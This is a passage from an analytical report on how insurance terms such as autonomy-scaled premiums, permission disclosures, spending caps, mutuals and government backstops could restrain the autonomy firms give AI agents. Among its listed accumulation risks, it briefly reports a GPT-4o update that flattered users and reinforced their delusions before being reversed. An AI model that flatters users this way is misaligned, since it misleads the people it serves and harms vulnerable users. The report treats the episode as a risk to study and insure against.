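An insurer can leave the retailer a larger share of each loss without knowing anything about the agent, but this works by giving the retailer less insurance. The share has to be a percentage, because a fixed deductible costs the retailer the same however large the loss. If a higher refund cap raises the typical serious loss from $100,000 to $400,000, a 20% share rises from $20,000 to $80,000, which gives the retailer a reason to think about the cap.

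A limit on what the policy covers can work as well as a perfect price if the insurer chooses the right limit, because the retailer will expand its agents' autonomy up to that limit and no further. Zhu drafts a clause that covers only the agents listed in the policy, with the tools and permissions listed for them. The main danger is drafting the clause so narrowly that a routine model update cancels the cover.

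Zhu also drafts a duty for the retailer to tell its insurer about any material change that gives the agent more autonomy, connects it to new systems, removes an approval step or greatly increases its transaction volume. Zhu's reason is that "expanded autonomy can change the risk more than revenue growth does". Once told, the insurer could adjust the premium mid-year.

A retailer might raise its agent's autonomy without telling the insurer. If the insurer finds out only when a claim arrives, its main penalty is refusing to pay. In the refund model, a retailer paying the premium for autonomy of 0.33 gains from secretly raising it only if the insurer would catch the change in fewer than about 35% of claims. Catching the change requires logs, so Zhu would also make keeping them a condition of payment for AI failures. The penalty has to be proportionate too, since courts and customers would object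 if an insurer refused a large claim over a trivial change.

With monitoring, the insurer doesn't have to trust the retailer's reports. If it had a live connection to the agent's permissions, it would see the cap disappear the same day. The car insurers' experience suggests that firms already planning to be careful would be the most willing to accept monitoring. Unless the insurer charged extra for refusing, it would therefore learn least about the firms it was most worried about.

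### When a discount for containment backfires

Insurers often charge lower premiums to firms with good controls. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on safety inspections, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25%. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also argues for tying AI premiums to safety standards and certification. Trout and colleagues add that the discount should depend on how strong the safeguard is, because some defences against malicious instructions work by design while others only guess which messages look suspicious.

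A discount on the whole premium for an agent can reward a safeguard that ends up raising claims. Suppose the retailer has a loss rate of 200, autonomy of 0.20 and an expected loss of $8,000. The insurer pays $6,400 of that, which is also the premium, ignoring expenses. The retailer then installs a fraud checker that halves the loss rate. The insurer expects claims to fall to $3,200, so it cuts the premium by 25%, to $4,800. But the checker makes more autonomy worthwhile. Even if the retailer chooses as carefully as it would without insurance, it moves to 0.33, and the insurer's expected claims rise to $8,900, 39% more than before the checker. If the retailer also takes its insurance into account, it moves to 0.71, and expected claims rise to $40,800.

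The insurer can avoid this by discounting the rate per unit of autonomy instead of the total. Its charge then falls from 160·a² to 80·a² once the checker is in place. If the retailer leaves autonomy at 0.20, its premium halves to $3,200. If it raises autonomy to 0.33, it pays $8,900. The retailer will probably still raise autonomy, since the checker makes the agent safer at every level, but it now pays for the extra claims. Car insurers that charge by the mile do the same when they give safer cars a lower rate per mile.

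Discounts on the total premium come from nuclear and cyber insurance, where they cause less trouble. A reactor has a maximum output, so a safer plant can't run ten times as much, and a firm that installs multi-factor authentication doesn't gain much new business from it. But firms often buy containment for agents so that the agents can do more.

### Which terms insurers use today

Insurers already use most of these terms somewhere, but only a few of them for agents.

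| Term | Use in other insurance | Use for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Premium that rises with use | Cars, by miles driven | Proposal by Trout and colleagues and Zhu |
| Charge for each action | None comparable | Proposal by Chen, tested in simulations and on a test database |
| Deductibles and limits | Almost all business policies | In use, often with a lower limit for AI losses |
| Cover for listed uses only | Common | Munich Re guarantees performance only for agreed uses; Zhu proposes listing permissions |
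| Duty to report added risk | German law requires it | Proposal by Zhu |
| Monitoring | Scans in cyber insurance | Quarterly tests of agents certified by AIUC; continuous records are a proposal |
| Discounts for controls | Nuclear and cyber insurance | AIUC promised them, with no published rates |

The entry on AIUC's discounts is based on Fortune (2025), which reported at the company's launch that its prices would reflect how safe a system is. AIUC has not said publicly how much less a safer agent costs to insure, or whether a higher spending cap raises the premium. Insurers publish few complete AI policies, so some may already contain terms that outsiders would take for proposals.

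According to IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025), cyber insurers are likely to ask firms to limit an agent's permissions to its task and to provide records of the tools it used. An insurer that collects those records to settle claims could later use them to set prices, as car insurers did with driving data.

Insurers also have a commercial reason to move away from fixed premiums. In the simulated market in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, a flat price caused adverse selection, and customers with low-risk agents left. An insurer that charged more for greater autonomy could offer careful customers a lower price, leaving its rivals with the firms that had removed their caps.

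## Where insurers have little influence

A premium that rises with an agent's autonomy affects a firm's choices only if the firm buys the policy, and only through losses the insurer would have to pay. Much of the harm agents could do doesn't meet both conditions, because the law may not make the firm pay for it or the firm may be large enough to carry the risk itself. Insurers also avoid covering losses that could hit many customers at once or exceed what they can afford.

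### Insurance follows liability

A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes. If the victims of an agent's mistakes can't or don't sue, their losses cost the insurer nothing and don't raise the premium.

In the refund model, suppose the retailer's loss rate is 100, its premium tracks its autonomy perfectly, and its customers lose a further 100·a² thousand dollars a year because the agent refuses valid claims. If courts made the retailer repay every customer, it would choose autonomy of 0.20, and customers would lose $4,000 a year and get it all back. If customers recovered only a tenth of their losses, the retailer would choose 0.31, and customers would lose $9,800 a year and get back about $1,000, even though the insurer has priced its own claims correctly in both cases.

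Negligence law also gives insurers little reason to price an agent's autonomy, which is mostly a matter of how much the agent does. A firm that took reasonable care owes nothing under negligence. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that this gives people a reason to be careful but not to do less of a risky activity. Suppose a retailer takes every reasonable precaution and its agent still wrongs one customer in every 1,000 refunds. If the agent goes from 10,000 refunds a year to 30,000, it wrongs 30 customers instead of ten, and the retailer owes none of them anything. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm whether or not it was careless, the retailer would compensate all 30, and its insurer would have a reason to charge for the extra refunds.

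In late 2026 neither the US nor the EU has a general law on who pays when an AI agent causes harm. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. From 9 December 2026, member states must apply the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software and AI as products and makes producers strictly liable for defects. But it compensates individuals only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a customer who was refused a refund. CSIS reports that the EU has also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the US, Congress has passed no AI liability law, and the states have mostly regulated the developers of the most powerful models. Illinois and New York require audits of these companies, and Illinois also requires them to report serious incidents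 within 72 hours. Schwarcz and Wolff note that California's 2025 law requires safety reports but limits fines to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people. Victims can still sue, but a deployer's liability depends mainly on its contracts and ordinary negligence law.

Some proposals would reduce liability in return for certification. Under a bill in Ohio, which was still in committee in August 2026, the state would license private organisations to verify AI systems. Courts would presume that a company with a verified system was not liable for the kinds of harm the verification covered. To overcome this presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence that the company had engaged in deliberate misconduct, misled the verifier or hidden a risk it discovered later. If the verifier checked how accurately a retailer's refund agent works but not how much it may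 pay out, the retailer could raise the agent's refund limit with less fear of a lawsuit, and its insurer would have less reason to object. CSIS supports licensing verifiers in a report sponsored by Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea.

Insurers still have some influence when the law is unclear. Policies that cover a firm's own losses, such as wrongful refunds, don't depend on liability. Courts can also apply ordinary negligence law to AI, as the tribunal did in Moffatt's case against Air Canada. According to CSIS, Abraham and Sharkey point out that existing policies already pay some AI claims. Uncertainty may also lead insurers to charge more, but a higher price for every firm gives none of them a reason to limit its agent.

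*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that insurers would do more good under clearer and stricter liability. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt this because they expect AI insurers to repeat the failures of cyber insurers.

### Firms that insure themselves

A company that can afford its agent's worst plausible mistake doesn't need an insurer to pay for it. A bank that earns $5 billion a year could absorb a $20 million loss, and without insurance it would avoid paying for the insurer's expenses and profit margin. Large firms often buy insurance anyway, partly for help with preventing losses and handling claims.

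Many firms set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists several advantages, including lower overheads, cover written to suit the parent, fewer demands for information, and direct access to reinsurers. But the parent sets the captive's policy. If a bank dropped the approval steps on its AI payment agents, its captive could raise the premium, but the money would stay within the group.

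A firm that insures itself has no moral hazard because it pays for its own losses, so it will limit its agents about as much as an uninsured firm would. A captive, which is an insurer owned by the firm it covers, has access to the firm's permission records. It could therefore charge each department for the authority it gives its agents, which an outside insurer can't easily do. A manager who had to pay for a higher cap out of the department's budget would think harder about raising it. This would work only if senior managers wanted the discipline.

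Insurers won't sell enough cover to the companies that develop the most capable models. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged the policy, said the industry lacked the capacity to cover such companies fully. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure.

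Anthropic warned investors that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as part of its application to sell shares to the public, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). Anthropic also said that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) reports that the company also faces rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance and has promised to cover some other parties' losses without any upper limit.

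Companies selling shares list almost everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a disaster is. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors is firmer evidence of a gap in insurance. It was five times OpenAI's reported cover, and Anthropic's insurance did not pay all of it. Semafor noted in October 2025 that Anthropic, which had raised $32 billion by then, would pay part of the settlement from its own funds.

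A company with that much money can pay for most accidents itself. Trout finds little evidence that the major developers are judgment-proof, and thinks it matters more that they are racing for market share, that rivals share the benefits of their safety research, and that their founders tend to be overconfident. An outside insurer might correct some of this, but a captive would probably share its parent's view of the risk.

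The shortage of cover also affects deployers. Developers decide which permissions a deployer's agent has by default, as Anthropic did when it made auto mode standard in Claude Code. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake would want to know how the developer had tested those defaults, but one with a few hundred million at stake has much less reason to spend money finding out.

### One defect and many policyholders

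Since three providers' models run over 80% of deployments, a faulty update could cause losses at thousands of firms on the same day. This makes AI agents expensive to insure even when the average loss is small.

In the earlier example, an insurer covers 1,000 retailers, each with a 1% chance every year of a $200,000 loss. If the losses are independent, it will pay no more than about $3.8 million in 199 years out of 200. Suppose instead that half of each retailer's risk comes from a provider's faulty update, which has a 1-in-200 chance each year of hitting all 1,000 at once. The insurer still expects to pay $2 million a year, but a bad update would cost it $200 million. If it kept that much available and paid investors 8% a year for the use of the money, this alone would cost $16,000 a year per retailer, against an expected loss of $2,000. Reinsurance could spread the risk more cheaply, but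 reinsurers would face claims from other insurers for the same update.

The cheaper solution is to exclude such losses from the policy, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now. The retailer then pays for a bad update unless it can recover the money from the provider, whose contract usually limits its liability.

The retailer's own containment does little to reduce the shared risk. The retailer can't inspect or repair the provider's model, and its safeguards may fail at the same time if they run on that model. A spending limit enforced by ordinary payment software would still work. If the limit capped losses at $5,000 a day and the fault lasted one day, the retailer's loss would fall from $200,000 to $5,000. But the insurer's total payout would fall only from $200 million to about $199.8 million, so the insurer would have little reason to lower that retailer's premium.

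The exclusion can also make the premium misleading. In an earlier example, containment prevented every failure except a rare one, and the retailer's expected loss still rose because it granted more autonomy. If that failure is a provider's fault and the policy excludes it, the insurer expects no claims and can charge almost nothing, which would wrongly suggest that the agent had become safe.

Trout and colleagues describe several other sources of accumulation risk:

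- **Cloud computing.** Three companies supply about 60% of the cloud services that agents depend on.
- **Popular applications.** Researchers found a flaw that could have exposed customer data through every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product.
- **Changes in the law.** One court ruling could make thousands of firms liable for something they all do. Unexpected legal changes nearly caused the US liability insurance market to collapse in the 1980s.
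- **Changes in a model's behaviour.** In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made GPT-4o more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because it flattered users and reinforced their delusions.

They also give reasons not to exaggerate the danger. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. A backup is most useful when a model stops working, and less so when the model keeps running but makes bad decisions, because the firm has to notice the problem before it can switch.

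Insurers could do more about accumulation risk by requiring spending limits across all their customers. If all 1,000 retailers had a $5,000 daily limit, the one-day fault would cost at most $5 million, which an ordinary insurer could cover. An insurer could therefore offer to cover upstream failures only for firms with hard limits on what their agents can spend. This would restrain autonomy more directly than most of the controls insurers now ask for, and retailers might accept it because the cover would be hard to get otherwise. Nobody appears to sell such a policy yet. Trout and colleagues similarly suggest economy-wide "circuit-breakers" that insurers would help to develop.

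### Losses beyond private capacity

The largest affirmative AI policies have limits far below the losses that worry people most. According to CSIS, Armilla offers up to $25 million in coverage and AIUC up to $50 million. The table shows how much of several actual and possible losses a $50 million policy would pay if it covered them, though not all of these losses involved AI agents.

| Loss | Size | Share that $50 million would pay |
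|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters used an AI-generated fake of executives to rob the engineering firm Arup | $25 million | All |
| Defamation claim against Google over AI-written search summaries | $110 million | 45% |
| Knight Capital's trading error | $440 million | 11% |
| Merck's claim after NotPetya | $1.4 billion | 4% |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| A major AI disaster imagined by Trout and colleagues | $100 billion | 0.05% |

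A policy limit reduces the insurer's stake in the worst losses. Suppose a firm insured for up to $50 million gives its agents access to its customers' control systems, and this raises the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 0.1% to 0.2%. Expected harm rises by $1 million a year, but the insurer's expected payout rises by only $50,000. Even if the premium matched the insurer's risk exactly, it would rise by a twentieth of the added harm.

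Companies in established industries can buy much more coverage, up to about $20 billion for a single company by Trout's estimate, spread over several policies. All US property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in capital, which has to cover hurricanes, car crashes and every other insured loss. Existing policies also almost certainly exclude war, nuclear accidents and the failure of critical infrastructure, which could be among the worst results of an AI disaster.

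Insurance cover for AI may well grow. Trout and colleagues think policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate, and that private insurers could cope with catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions. Abraham and Sharkey predict that worries about whether AI is insurable "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Both predictions could be right about ordinary business losses, such as those from an agent with access to a few hundred thousand dollars. Even then, insuring against a $100 billion disaster would remain a problem.

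Losing cover suddenly could also do damage. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted large building projects and grounded airlines until governments stepped in. Trout and colleagues estimate that a similar withdrawal after a $100 billion disaster, along with falling investment, could cost the US several trillion dollars in lost output over five years.

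### Remedies that could restrain autonomy

Trout proposes making a few leading AI developers buy at least about $2 billion of insurance against specified catastrophes. The insurer could not exclude harms such as infrastructure failure or biological attacks, and developers could not buy the cover from insurers they own. Trout contrasts this with a broad mandate that would make thousands of developers and deployers buy, say, $100 million of cover each. Under the broad mandate, insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes where they could, and spend little on any one customer.

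A broad insurance mandate could even increase the autonomy that deployers grant. In the refund model, insurance at a fixed premium raised the autonomy the retailer granted from 0.33 to 0.71. A law that required every retailer to buy that policy would have the same effect unless it also made premiums rise with autonomy.

Too few insurers are willing to provide the cover that the narrow mandate would require. Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of cover for 6% to 10% of the limit each year, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5%. Trout doesn't expect an adequate supply of cover far above $500 million. Developers could insure each other through a mutual, as nuclear operators did. The mutual would return its surplus to members, which lowers the price, and each member would have a reason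 to monitor the others. If developers didn't form one, the government could threaten to make existing insurers provide the cover jointly.

A mutual for AI developers would have far fewer members than the nuclear industry's mutual. If five companies each paid $150 million a year, they would need nearly three years to collect enough for a single $2 billion claim. They would have to promise extra payments after an accident, as US nuclear operators already do. Rivals may also refuse to show each other unreleased models, though an independent staff of inspectors could reduce that problem. Nobody has claims data for these disasters, but Trout argues that insurers price a risk much better once they have to think about it, even with poor models, as they did for terrorism after 2001.

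The mutual could limit the autonomy developers build into their products, for example by charging more for agents that can act on critical systems without approval. It would have little influence on a retailer's refund cap, because the cap hardly affects the chance of a catastrophe.

Direct regulation can reach firms over which insurers have little influence. A regulator could require human approval for certain actions, whatever the firm's premium. The law could also require companies to report failures, which Schwarcz and Wolff prefer to new liability. CSIS wants a national incident database modelled on the one that collects anonymous reports from American pilots. Reporting alone wouldn't restrain an agent, but it would show regulators and insurers which permissions cause the most trouble.

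The AI developer Anthropic has also asked for mandatory checks on AI and has delayed training its next model, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). The checks would presumably apply more to developers' models than to the permissions a retailer gives its agents.

The main objection to direct rules is that regulators also don't know which safeguards work best, as Schwarcz and Wolff accept. Governments sometimes postpone rules even after passing a law, as the EU has done. But regulators don't need a precise estimate of the risk to set a simple requirement for human approval of irreversible actions that could cause billions in damage.

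### Remedies that mainly pay for losses

A catastrophe bond moves risk from insurers to investors. Investors put up, say, $200 million, which an independent company holds, and receive interest above the usual rate. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer takes the money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds to cover earthquake risk. An AI bond would also need a clear trigger, but a defective model has no equivalent of an earthquake's magnitude. Investors might charge more to cover a riskier developer, but they wouldn't inspect anyone's agents, so the bond would do little to limit the autonomy firms grant them.

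Government backstops can pay for far more. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US nuclear operator first buys private insurance, then all operators contribute to a second layer, and the government stands behind both. CSIS describes a version for AI proposed by Trout and colleagues, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. The first two layers give companies a financial reason to prevent accidents. By contrast, Trout and colleagues consider the US terrorism insurance programme, created in 2002, a subsidy that has encouraged moral hazard.

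A government backstop for AI losses would affect how companies behave before any catastrophe. A company that expects the government to pay for everything above $20 billion has no financial reason to prevent a $50 billion loss from becoming a $100 billion one. CSIS overlooks this when it argues that a backstop would cost nothing if a catastrophe never happened. It does recognise that AI is harder to define than nuclear power, which has about 100 reactors in known places. Lawmakers would have to decide in advance which model failures count and who certifies them. Otherwise, victims could wait years for courts to settle the question, as Merck did after NotPetya.

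Compensation funds restrain companies even less. The US pays for some oil spills from a fund financed by a tax on each barrel, and careful and careless companies pay the same rate. Trout thinks such a fund makes sense only alongside strict regulation.

A government backstop could restrain autonomy if developers paid for it according to risk. Trout has suggested charging them premiums for disasters that private insurers can't cover, which would work like a tax on dangerous systems. If the premium rose when a developer let its agents control power grids or payment networks without approval, the developer would have a reason to keep the approval step. The government would first have to estimate how much that step lowers the risk, with no more claims data than private insurers have.
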